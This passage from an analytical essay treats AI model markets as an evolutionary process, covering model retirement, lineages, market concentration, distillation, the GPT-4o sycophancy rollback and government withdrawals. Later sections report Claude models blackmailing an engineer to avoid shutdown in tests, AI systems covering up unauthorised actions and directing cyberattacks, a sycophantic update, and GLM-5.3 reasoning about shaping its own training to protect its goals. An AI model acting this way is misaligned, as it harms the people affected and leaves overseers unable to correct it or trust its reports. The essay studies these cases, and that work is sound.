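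When a developer retires a model, customers can also lose successful versions they made from it. Some businesses fine-tune a model by training it further on their own examples, and OpenAI shuts down these versions on the same schedule as their base models. If the shoe shop had fine-tuned a model that handled refunds perfectly, it would lose that version too. It could use its examples to fine-tune a newer model, but OpenAI plans to stop existing customers from starting new fine-tuning jobs in January 2027. Developers also withdraw tools for building agents. OpenAI's *Deprecations* records that in June 2026 the company gave users of Agent Builder almost six months' notice of its shutdown.

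However, retirement does not always make a model permanently unavailable. Anthropic preserves the weights of its retired models and hopes to make them available again. After some users complained, OpenAI (2026) brought GPT-4o back to ChatGPT. It retired the model there in February 2026 but left it available to other companies' software. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for some of the Claude models they host, so a model can be retired on one platform while it still runs on another.

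### Does faster replacement mean stronger selection?

Models can be replaced quickly without any selection. Suppose every developer retires its model after 16 months and all of its customers move to the successor. No developer's line of models gains or loses users, so the selection term in the Price equation is zero and all the change comes through transmission, even if the successors reuse the old models' weights, training data or methods. Detecting selection would require looking at which developers gained users, or which experimental models a developer chose to build on.

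When people do choose between variants, replacing them more often gives selection more chances to act. But each trial is then shorter, and a short trial provides less evidence. Animal breeders use a formula that shows how these effects combine:

gain per round = i × r × s

Here s is the standard deviation of true performance among the candidates, and r is the correlation between measured and true performance. The number i depends on how strictly the breeder chooses and is about 0.56 when the better of two candidates survives.

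Suppose the shoe shop's agent resolves 80% of complaints. In each round, the shop tests two new versions, whose true success rates vary around the current version's with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, and keeps the one that does better in the test. Over a year, the shop has enough complaints for 12,000 trials of each of the two candidates, divided equally among the rounds. The next table shows the expected progress, assuming that useful variation never runs out.

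| Rounds per year | Complaints per version in each round | Correlation (r) | Gain per round (points) | Gain per year (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,000 | 0.81 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 12 | 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.10 | 1.2 |
| 52 | 231 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 2.7 |

Faster selection still produces more progress, even though the weekly trials measure true performance poorly. This is because the errors in different rounds tend to cancel out as the small improvements add up. But 52 times as many rounds produce only 12 times as much progress, so counting rounds greatly exaggerates the advantage.

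Harms that appear late are a more serious problem because extra rounds of selection can't make up for them. Suppose the versions that seem to resolve more complaints do so partly by discouraging refunds, and some of the discouraged customers stop buying from the shop six months later. If each point of apparent improvement eventually loses the shop as much money as 1.5 points of real improvement would have earned, the weekly process appears to gain 2.7 points but loses the equivalent of about four. A trial lasting a year or more would reveal much of this loss before the shop chose a version. Fast selection improves early results more than slow selection does, so it does more damage when those improvements come at the expense of later results.

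Bankruptcy, by contrast, would eventually reflect the lost customers and everything else that cost the shop money, but it might take years. By then the shop might have corrected the problem and still be unable to pay its debts.

The same delay affects developers. If a harm takes a year to become visible, a developer that releases a new model every two months will have released about six more by then, and any of them may have inherited the cause. But once the developer understands the problem, it can release a corrected model next and move customers over within months. An industry in which a tenth of firms close each year would need much longer to get rid of a bad practice by closures alone.

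Changing tasks can help or hurt fast selection. A shoe shop may get mostly questions about late parcels in December and mostly returns in January. If it chose its agent once a year, based on December's results, it would have the wrong specialist for much of the year. Monthly selection would do no better if the questions changed again just as each month's winner took over. Fast selection works when conditions last for several rounds, so that an agent chosen for its recent success still faces the tasks it was good at.

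## Studies of model ancestry and how many independent families exist

The shoe shop's weekly trials produced improvements only because each round brought new candidates that differed in useful ways. Market selection likewise depends on how many different models are available. Researchers have studied this using records of which existing models developers used to build new ones, market share figures, and tests of whether separate models make the same mistakes.

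### Family trees of open models

Hugging Face is a website where developers publish models whose weights anyone can download. People often fine-tune one of these models and publish the result with a tag that names the parent. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) used these tags to build family trees from 1.86 million models. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, heads a tree of 147 models that spans five generations. Of Granite's 18 direct children, five are fine-tuned models and 13 are quantized copies, which store the same weights less precisely so that the model can run on cheaper hardware.

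Some trees reach nearly 40 generations, but most fine-tuned models are close to the root. Laufer and colleagues counted 191,072 links from a parent to a fine-tuned child but only 40,922 chains that continue to a grandchild, so about four-fifths of fine-tuned models come directly from a model with no recorded fine-tuning parent.

Their counts also imply that two fine-tuned models picked at random have about a 1 in 152 chance of sharing a parent, the same as if 152 equally popular models had produced them all. But many of these parents are closely related. For instance, Laufer and colleagues put two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen1.5 model in separate families because developers often release each size as its own base model.

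If we group models by developer, however, one developer's models now dominate, though they took over from another's within about two years. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) followed about 1,500 prominent open language models and the versions people made from them. Qwen models were the parents of 1% of new versions in January 2024 and 69% in February 2026. The share from Meta's Llama models peaked at 44% in August 2024 and then fell to 11%.

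*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) used a broader count and found less concentration. It covered downloads of 851,000 models, including image generators, up to August 2025. Google, Meta and OpenAI had 40% to 60% of downloads before late 2022. The share held by developers outside the top 20 later rose from about 20% to more than half, even when downloads of adapted models were credited to the developers of their base models. However, some of the apparent variety is repackaging. Among models less than a year old, the most downloaded publisher was a community group that mainly converts other developers' models to run on personal computers.

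### Directed change between parent and child

Laufer and colleagues also compared the tag text of related models, which lists details such as license, languages and task. Models in the same family had more similar tags than random pairs did, as expected if traits are inherited. But siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent, which blind variation would not produce.

For example, suppose a parent has ten yes-or-no traits and two children, each with two traits changed at random. Each child differs from the parent in two traits, but the children differ from each other in about three, because the same traits seldom change in both. If the same two traits are deliberately changed in both children, each still differs from the parent in two traits, but the children are identical.

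Individual traits also changed in consistent directions. A child's license differed from its parent's in 15% of cases. The new license was usually less restrictive, sometimes apparently in violation of the parent's terms. Laufer and colleagues found an ordering of the 20 most common licenses in which 84% of these changes went in the same direction, whereas only about half of random changes would follow any given order. Children also supported fewer languages than their parents, most often keeping English, and their documentation was about half as long.

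Laufer and colleagues suggest that market pressure may explain some of these trends. But their comparison of parents with children measures only the transmission term of the Price equation, so it can't show whether the changed versions attracted more users. The tags are also an imperfect guide to behavior. Fine-tuning software fills in some of the documentation automatically, so two siblings could have similar documentation because their makers used the same program.

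### Market shares among developers

Family trees can't cover the models that companies pay most for, because the developers of those models keep the weights private and publish little about ancestry. Market shares give a rough idea of how many developers are competing. Economists often summarize them with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squared percentage shares. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and four equal firms score 4 × 25² = 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same score.

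Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic receives 55% of what companies spend on model APIs, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%. These shares give an index of about 4,070. They are approximate, since Menlo has invested in Anthropic and its report draws on a survey of nearly 400 US decision-makers. The next table compares these shares with other estimates.

| What the shares measure | Date | Index | Equivalent number of equal developers |
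|---|---|---|---|
| Company spending on model access (Menlo Ventures) | September 2026 | about 4,070 | 2.5 |
| Services that run models for customers (*Tiered Super-Moore's Law*) | Early 2026 | 2,086 | 4.8 |
| Usage on OpenRouter (*Artificial Intelligence*) | July 2026 | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| New versions of open language models (Lambert and Brand) | February 2026 | about 4,900 | 2 |

The second row comes from *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), which found that the index had fallen from 4,558 in early 2023 as OpenAI's share dropped from 65% to 34%. The paper calls the market moderately concentrated, which fits the 2010 US merger guidelines, but the 2023 guidelines lowered the threshold for high concentration from 2,500 to 1,800 (*The Same Ledger, Different Verdicts*, 2026).

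OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many developers' models, looks the most competitive. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of AI supply chains, reports that no developer had more than 19% of usage there. But Longpre and colleagues did not use OpenRouter's figures because its customers are unrepresentative and it attracts demand for models that are hard to get elsewhere. Concentration also depends on the task. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) found that a few developers dominated programming, translation, legal work and health even on OpenRouter.

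People spend the most on different model lineages from the ones they copy most. *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026) reports Menlo's breakdown of US companies' spending on open models, in which Kimi, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, receives 61% and Qwen only 3%. Qwen's fitness is therefore very high when measured by successors but very low when measured by spending.

A market with few developers can still be competitive. According to Menlo Ventures, Anthropic's share rose from 40% to 55% in one year, while Google's fell from 21% to 9%. Many customers can also compare suppliers. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, reports that 56.8% of the businesses using the payments company Ramp paid for AI in October 2026, 44.8% paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI, so at least half of the paying businesses paid both. However, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The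 Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found that most firms concentrate their use on one model, and that those using several seem to be experimenting.

### Separate families that make the same mistakes

Even two or three developers would offer a real choice if their models failed in different ways. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models that both miss a multiple-choice question pick the same wrong answer. They used results from two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and one with 349.

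| Leaderboard | Same wrong answer | Expected if models picked wrong answers at random |
|---|---|---|
| Helm | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 42% | 13% |

Models agreed more often when they came from the same company or had the same architecture (the arrangement of a network's parts). More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture. When a Google model and one from the company Writer were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, although neither company had announced any connection between them.

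Some of this agreement would occur even among models with nothing in common. Question writers include wrong answers that look right, and a tempting one will attract many models, as it does many students. Comparing the models' agreement with the figures expected from random guessing therefore makes them look more alike than they are. But this doesn't easily explain why models from the same company agree more than models from different companies do.

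Kim and colleagues also simulated employers that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. The models may have been right to reject some of these applicants, since every employer was filling the same job. But an applicant whom one model wrongly ranked low would have been much less likely than usual to be ranked high by another.

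*Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* (Spiro, 2026) lists 14 features of neural networks that different groups invented independently, three to five times each. One is attention, which lets a network give more weight to the relevant parts of its input. Separate lineages can therefore share a trait without copying it, probably because it works. Spiro counts only about 20 major research groups, compared with millions of species in biology.

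Spiro also collected 568 experiments in which researchers removed a component from a network. Performance improved in 13% of them, whereas only 1% to 6% of mutations are beneficial in the organisms used for comparison. Spiro attributes the gap to directed search. I doubt that the 13% figure can support this explanation, because it seems to depend heavily on how the experiments were collected. In a larger set that also included replacements and adjustments, none of the 140 experiments that Spiro gathered by hand showed an improvement, compared with 15.3% of those that a language model extracted from papers.

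An earlier study by Spiro compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events and found a correlation of 0.77 between their errors. At that correlation, averaging all three forecasts reduces error only as much as averaging 1.2 independent ones, and averaging forecasts from a thousand equally correlated models would be equivalent to averaging 1.3. Not all of the correlation is due to the models, because when something unlikely happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction.

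Models that share many factual errors may still compete differently. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) describes a simulated market in which four firms let models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek set their prices. The models had very different strategic tendencies. When each firm used a different model, prices and profits showed less sign of collusion than in the average market where all four used the same one. Partly mixed markets showed no significant difference, so a market may need quite a lot of variety before differences between models affect the outcome.

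### Copying between lineages

Models from different developers may resemble each other because they learned from much of the same public text. They may also have learned from each other through distillation, in which a developer collects answers from a "teacher" model and trains a "student" model to produce similar ones. The developer doesn't need the teacher's weights, so a company can distill a rival's model by paying for access and saving the answers.

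AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes several cases from researchers' own papers. In February 2026, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan reported using OpenAI's GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents working on programming problems, then using the plans to train a smaller model to organize such teams. In an earlier project, researchers at the same university selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a Qwen model further. Alibaba's own researchers have trained Qwen models on material from GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

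The family trees on Hugging Face miss this kind of inheritance because the tags record which model's weights a developer started with, not which model's answers the new model learned from. Boudry and Friederich's point that AI lineages are tangled applies strongly here. Some of OpenAI's influence may have passed through Qwen to the thousands of models built on it.

The extent of distillation is disputed. In September 2026, the NSA and two other US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including the makers of Kimi, DeepSeek, GLM and Qwen, of distilling American models on an industrial scale (Defense One, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, 2026). These four model families receive about 90% of US companies' spending on open models, according to Menlo. OpenAI made a similar accusation against Moonshot (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling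 models*, 2026). A US official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had caught up. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying that better engineering, data and model design had also contributed.

Distillation copies only some of a model's traits. Fox News reports Anthropic's allegation that three Chinese developers used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic argues that models trained this way are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. It has a commercial interest in saying so, but the argument is plausible because the new model learns from the original only through the collected answers. If a developer asks mostly programming questions, those answers will include few refusals of dangerous requests.

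### Traits that spread by accident

When only a few lineages compete, traits that don't affect success can become universal by chance. Suppose five lineages of models compete, and 20 traits, such as frequent use of certain phrases, make no difference to sales. Each trait occurs in just one lineage, chosen at random. If one lineage takes the whole market, we should expect about 20 × 1/5 = 4 of the traits to become universal. The chance that none do is about 1%. If two lineages survive and split the market equally, we should expect about eight of the traits to each end up in half of the market.

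Now suppose there are 1,000 firms, each of the 20 traits occurs in 200 of them, and 100 firms survive. If a trait has no effect on survival, about 20 of the 100 survivors will have it, give or take four. The chance that all 100 will have it is practically zero.

If nearly every surviving firm in a large industry does something, it probably helps them survive, unless they all copied it from the same place. When nearly every AI model shares a trait, that is much weaker evidence that the market favored it, because the models may have inherited it from a few common ancestors. Having few independent lineages also makes the selection term in the Price equation less reliable. A trait that has no effect on growth will typically show a chance correlation with it of about 0.5, positive or negative, across five lineages, but only about 0.03 across 1,000 firms.

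Harmful traits can spread in the same way. Suppose one lineage grows 10% faster than its rivals because it writes better code, but also has a flaw that reduces its growth by 2%. It still grows about 8% faster than its rivals (1.10 × 0.98 ≈ 1.08), so the flaw spreads with it. Among 1,000 firms, some would probably have the strength without the flaw and would gradually pull ahead. With only five lineages, there may be no such competitor, in which case the flaw will remain until a developer notices and removes it.

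### What can vary above the base model

One reply is that counting base models misses most of the variety. People have published hundreds of thousands of fine-tuned versions on Hugging Face, and businesses write their own instructions for their agents. A thousand shoe shops could each run a different agent on the same model, and the market could select among those agents.

This is a good reply for traits that the shops control. Each shop can choose its own refund limit, its tone of voice, its agent's tools and memory, and when to involve a person. If shops choose these settings independently, useful ones can spread much as useful practices do among firms, and a useless one is unlikely to become universal by chance.

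Instructions have less influence over what the underlying model can recognize. Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, proves a version of this for models with fixed weights. If a model treats two situations as identical, instructions or examples do not enable it to tell them apart, but further training can. The experiments used only very small models, so it is unclear how often this limit matters in commercial ones.

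Suppose the model can't tell a genuine photo of a damaged shoe from a doctored one. A shop could tell its agent to look out for fakes, but that would only make the agent more suspicious of every photo. To fix this, the shop would have to fine-tune the model, give the agent a tool that detects doctored images, or switch to another model. If no shop did any of these, all thousand agents would remain equally easy to fool, and competition among them could not fix the problem.

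Fine-tuning allows more traits to vary, including the languages a model handles well and the tasks it specializes in. In Laufer and colleagues' data, 23% of child models had a different task from their parent. But fine-tuning is most freely available for open models, which account for 19% of companies' usage and only 4% of their spending, according to Menlo. Companies spend mostly on models whose weights they can't download, so much of the variety among commercial agents probably lies in their instructions and tools.

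Even there, counting agents can overstate the number of independent variants. If 800 of the thousand shops copied their instructions from the same popular template, they would also have copied any useless or harmful rules in it. These shops would count as closer to one lineage than to 800.

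## Evidence on who decides which AI systems continue

Which AI systems continue depends on who chooses among them and what information they have. In commercial AI, most of the choices are made by the businesses that buy access to models and the developers that release and withdraw them, though governments have begun to intervene. Researchers have good data on what businesses buy, but the evidence on developers and governments comes from a few cases, described mostly by the developers themselves.

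### What businesses buy

Demirer and colleagues used two sets of records to study demand for language models. They collected daily prices, speeds and usage from OpenRouter for hundreds of models, and analyzed usage for 2025. They also obtained records from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, showing how much each firm used each model between July 2023 and June 2025.

Both datasets come from companies that sell access to models, and three of the study's four authors work for Microsoft or Amazon. OpenRouter earns a percentage of what its customers spend. It also publishes rankings of the most-used models and gives apps a 1% discount for letting it count their usage. The rankings count tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, so a model that writes long answers ranks above an equally popular one that writes short answers. Promotions also affect the rankings. xAI's Grok Code Fast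 1 gained a large share within a week of its launch in August 2025, helped by subsidized prices and deals with coding apps, including one that offered it free. The Azure records cover a different group of firms but include only models that Microsoft hosted, which were mainly OpenAI's at the time.

On OpenRouter, the leading models changed quickly. The ten most-used models in December 2025 accounted for about 60% of usage, and none of them had existed in February. The leading developers also changed. Anthropic's share peaked at 50% early in the year, Google's rose to just over 40% by midyear, and xAI took usage from both after August.

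However, customers often moved to a newer model from the same developer. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, usage of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as usage of the new model rose, with little effect on OpenAI's GPT-4o or Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Claude 4 Sonnet later displaced Claude 3.7 in the same way. If we count the Sonnet models as one lineage, this turnover belongs in the transmission term of the Price equation, because Anthropic replaced one design with another and its customers mostly followed.

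Other launches took little usage from existing models. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was fast and cheap, and Grok Code Fast 1 both seem to have attracted new usage. In a growing market, a model can therefore lose share without losing any customers. Demirer and colleagues inferred these effects from usage before and after each launch, with no comparison group, so other events at the same time could have affected the results.

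Firms have become more willing to try several models. In mid-2023, more than 75% of the firms on Azure used only one model in a given month, and by mid-2025 only slightly more than half did. But most firms with several models still gave one of them over 90% of their usage. Even a small trial can reveal a large difference. If the shoe shop sent 1,000 of its 10,000 monthly conversations to a rival agent, it could reliably detect a gap of five percentage points in the share of complaints resolved, but it would usually miss a gap of one point.

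### How buyers respond to price and capability

Several companies can host the same open model, so Demirer and colleagues could compare usage of identical weights at different prices. A host's usage fell by about 1.1% for each 1% increase in its price. Some of this drop was automatic, because OpenRouter's software chooses the host, partly on price, for customers who let it. The estimate is also weak evidence about competition between different models, since a customer who changes hosts keeps the same model.

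Price alone doesn't determine which models customers choose. Open models cost about 87% less than closed ones with the same benchmark scores, yet they accounted for only about a quarter of usage in December 2025. Demirer and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks may miss real differences in ability, or that customers may worry about privacy, reputation or support.

The data also bear on Müller and colleagues' argument that people will breed AI for cognitive capacity and gradually lose control of it. Demirer and colleagues measured capability with an index of eight benchmarks. In December 2025, the best available model scored above 0.7, but about 90% of usage went to models that scored roughly 0.6 or less. Customers used more capable models for programming (0.51 on average) than for translation (0.32). Many buyers evidently stop paying for extra capability once a model is good enough for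 the task. But usage still moved toward more capable models during 2025, when the score of the model behind the median token rose from 0.30 to 0.44. More capable models also kept becoming affordable, even for a shop that wanted only adequate performance.

### What buyers can and cannot see

A customer on OpenRouter can see a model's price, speed and reliability, how much text it accepts at once, and what the host does with customers' data. Benchmark scores are also easy to find. The eight benchmarks in the index cover knowledge, science, mathematics, programming, following instructions and reasoning about long documents. None measures whether an agent serves its owner's interests when the owner isn't checking.

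Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect buyers to want agents that are capable, know their preferences and act on them faithfully. They predict strong demand for benchmarks and personal recommendations, but think consumers will be right to worry about developers gaming the benchmarks. Faithfulness is hardest to judge when the user has many preferences. A house seller mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, while a house buyer may care about schools, commuting time, noise and dozens of other things, and may not manage to tell an agent all of them.

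The shoe shop is more like the house buyer than it may seem. It wants low refund costs, but also satisfied customers and honest treatment of valid claims. It can count refunds and complaints, but not the customers with valid claims who gave up after a vague answer. If it chooses agents by refunds and complaints, it may favor the agent that leads the most customers to give up valid claims.

Usage data show which model a customer kept but not why. Many customers continued to use Claude 3.7 Sonnet after Claude 4 Sonnet came out with better benchmark scores. Demirer and colleagues take this as evidence that the models differ in ways that benchmarks miss. Some of those customers may have preferred the older model's behavior, while others may have put off testing a replacement.

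### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Developers can examine a model before anyone buys it and then change or reject it, but they can also misjudge it. On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update made ChatGPT more sycophantic. In the last stage of training, the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI combines signals for several qualities, including correctness, safety and whether users like the response. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory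 and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how individually harmless changes can combine in this way. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.8, while users' ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. If users' ratings make up 12% of the total score, the honest answer scores higher, with 0.94 against about 0.81. Three changes that each shift 12% of the weight toward what users like would all pass if OpenAI tested them separately. Together they raise the weight on what users like to 36%, and the flattering answer scores higher, with about 0.84 against 0.82.

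OpenAI then launched the update on the basis of favorable test results, despite vague doubts from some of its expert testers. The model had done well in standard tests of its behavior. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group of users and compares their reactions with those of other users. The expert testers with doubts said the model felt slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the company had no launch test for it.

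The A/B test was a poor check on this error because it relied on much the same evidence as the new reward signal. Training had pushed the model toward answers users approved of, and the test then showed that users approved of them. The expert testers offered more independent evidence, but they couldn't quantify it.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. That night it changed the model's standing instructions, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. OpenAI also began adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process and committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception, even when A/B tests look good.

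Neither account mentions lost revenue. Within five days, OpenAI removed a version that its test users had liked because it conflicted with the company's published standards for model behavior. Bankruptcy would have taken far longer and might never have removed it, since people who enjoy flattery may keep paying for it. Users contributed to the correction, because their feedback was among the signals OpenAI watched that weekend. A thumbs-up records a reaction to one answer, and people may judge a flattering model differently after a few days of conversation. OpenAI published no figures from the A/B test, so it is unclear how strongly users preferred the new version at first.

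### Why some users fought for GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. People protested online under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analyzed 1,482 posts with the hashtag from the nine days around the change. About 13% described depending on GPT-4o for work or other practical tasks, and 27% described an emotional attachment to it. Some people had spent a lot of time learning its quirks and building their work around it. Others thought GPT-5 was less creative or disliked its manner, and one wrote, "I don't care if your new model is smarter." Many objected most to losing the choice. The posts were all in English, on one platform, and from only 381 accounts, and people often exaggerate in public protests. The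 posts help explain why some users objected, but they don't show how many others agreed.

The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called the decision to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT a "calculated breach of trust", but this time OpenAI retired the model permanently, in February 2026. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says that business and education customers could keep using it in their customized versions of ChatGPT until April 3.

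OpenAI justified retiring GPT-4o partly by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure implies very low fitness, but OpenAI had influenced it. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) notes that the company had brought the model back only for paying subscribers, so most users could not have chosen it. Subscribers had to select it in place of the default. A developer that controls the default can, even unintentionally, make a model unpopular and then cite its unpopularity as a reason to retire it.

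Some of what people liked about GPT-4o outlasted the model. OpenAI says that feedback from users who preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that ChatGPT now lets people adjust how warm and enthusiastic it is. OpenAI's *Model release notes* describe GPT-5.3 Instant as also responding to feedback, about tone, relevance and conversational flow. The April 2025 rollback is a single case, but OpenAI seems to regularly adjust successive models in response to users' feedback about style.

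That practice doesn't have to produce sycophancy. A warm model can still tell people they are wrong, and adjustable settings mean OpenAI doesn't have to give everyone the personality that scores best on average. But warmth and agreement may be correlated. If users who ask for a friendlier model also give higher ratings to one that agrees with them, a developer trying to increase only warmth could increase both.

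### How far developers get the traits they want

A developer that notices a bad trait still has to remove it. Anthropic faced this problem with its Claude 4 models, which sometimes took seriously harmful actions in fictional test scenarios, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, traced most of the model's misbehavior in test scenarios to a gap in Anthropic's safety training. Nearly all of that training had consisted of ordinary chats, but in the tests the model acted on its own with tools such as email. The researchers think the model fell back there on what it had learned about AI from its original training text, which included science fiction. Consistent with this, it misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

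They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 further on different sets of examples and measured how often it misbehaved in three kinds of scenario: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Additional training | Size (millions of tokens) | Rate of misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Good behavior in similar scenarios | 30 | 15% |
| The same, with better ethical reasoning | about 30 | about 3% |
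| A larger set with better reasoning | about 85 | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | 3 | about 1% |

About 10,000 examples of an AI doing the right thing in similar scenarios removed only a third of the misbehavior. Examples in which the AI also explained its reasons worked much better. The most efficient examples barely resembled the test, because a person faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. The misbehavior rate was 19% when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document about how Claude should act and why.

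Training on scenarios like the test had a more serious drawback, which the table doesn't show. Anthropic used such scenarios to train Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the model's rate of blackmail fell almost to zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with the broader methods. The blackmail test alone would have shown almost no difference between the two models. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such narrow training makes misbehavior harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

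Kutasov and colleagues found several methods that carried over better. In one experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about AI behaving well reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. In another, training on documents about the constitution brought improvements that lasted through later reinforcement learning, which trains a model using reward signals. But they don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training environments reward cheating. This exception is important because a developer that trains models on users' approval or on test results may be creating such an environment.

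Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) gave a less encouraging assessment in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey, who works on the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside neural networks, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. Claude and other AI systems had also directed cyberattacks at real people and systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

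The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues showed that some training carries over to new situations, and Lindsey's remarks suggest that much of it still doesn't. Boudry and Friederich were right that developers deliberately shape their models, but this evidence concerns how accurately they do it. Developers can usually improve a test's results once they know what it measures. They have much less control over how the model behaves in untested situations, and a shop's customers will create many of these.

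### Models that reason about their own training

Unlike dog breeders, AI developers can no longer be sure that their models don't know what they are being selected for. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behavior, reported in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (2026) that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, occasionally reasoned without prompting about how its actions during training would affect future models. It seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted, but Apollo warned that the same kind of reasoning could also preserve bad goals.

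A model that behaves differently when it recognizes that it is in training could weaken selection, because training can only reward or penalize what the model actually does. Suppose a model would mislead customers about refunds in a real shop but answers honestly whenever it recognizes that it is in training. The developer would then see only honest answers. With no dishonest answers to penalize, training may leave the model's behavior in the shop unchanged.

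Boudry and Friederich considered an agent that hides its selfishness from the people selecting it, and replied that such an agent would already have to be selfish. GLM-5.3's reasoning suggests that a model might try to protect its goals from training without starting out selfish. A model that tries to preserve the goals it thinks its developers intended would also preserve any it had misunderstood. But occasional reasoning in one model falls far short of showing that a model can successfully protect a goal from training, and a model that correctly understood its developers might make their work easier.

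Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so developers can check more than the answer. But according to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. Lindsey's team is therefore working on methods that inspect the network's internal activity directly. If those methods work, developers could select against some hidden traits before they affect anyone. Otherwise, developers will have to rely more on outward behavior, as dog breeders do, while their models become better at working out what the developers want.

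### Removal by governments

In 2026 the US government forced a developer to withdraw models from the market, as described in Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). In June, an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. By its own terms, the order did not create a licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare concludes that the United States now has a licensing system in practice.

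Unlike bankruptcy, government action can come before a product causes any loss and can take into account people who neither buy nor sell it. A government can also remove a model that is popular and profitable. A shoe shop that had built its agent on one of the two Anthropic models would have had to switch to another model in June, however well the agent was working. But officials may act for reasons that have little to do with a model's traits, such as trade policy or a dispute with its developer.

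The withdrawal lasted 19 days, about 4% of the median service life of Anthropic's retired models, so it probably had little direct effect on how widely people used the two models. It could affect later models more if developers change them to avoid a similar order. OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 shows that the government can influence a launch without withdrawing a model. Two interventions in one country are too few to show which traits governments will remove or whether they will do so consistently.

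### Correcting errors or pleasing raters

On an optimistic view, the developers and governments that choose AI systems correct errors that bankruptcy would miss, and do so much sooner. On a pessimistic view, they favor whatever pleases the people rating the systems. The GPT-4o update supports both views. OpenAI launched it because users approved of it, then withdrew it because it broke the company's standards.

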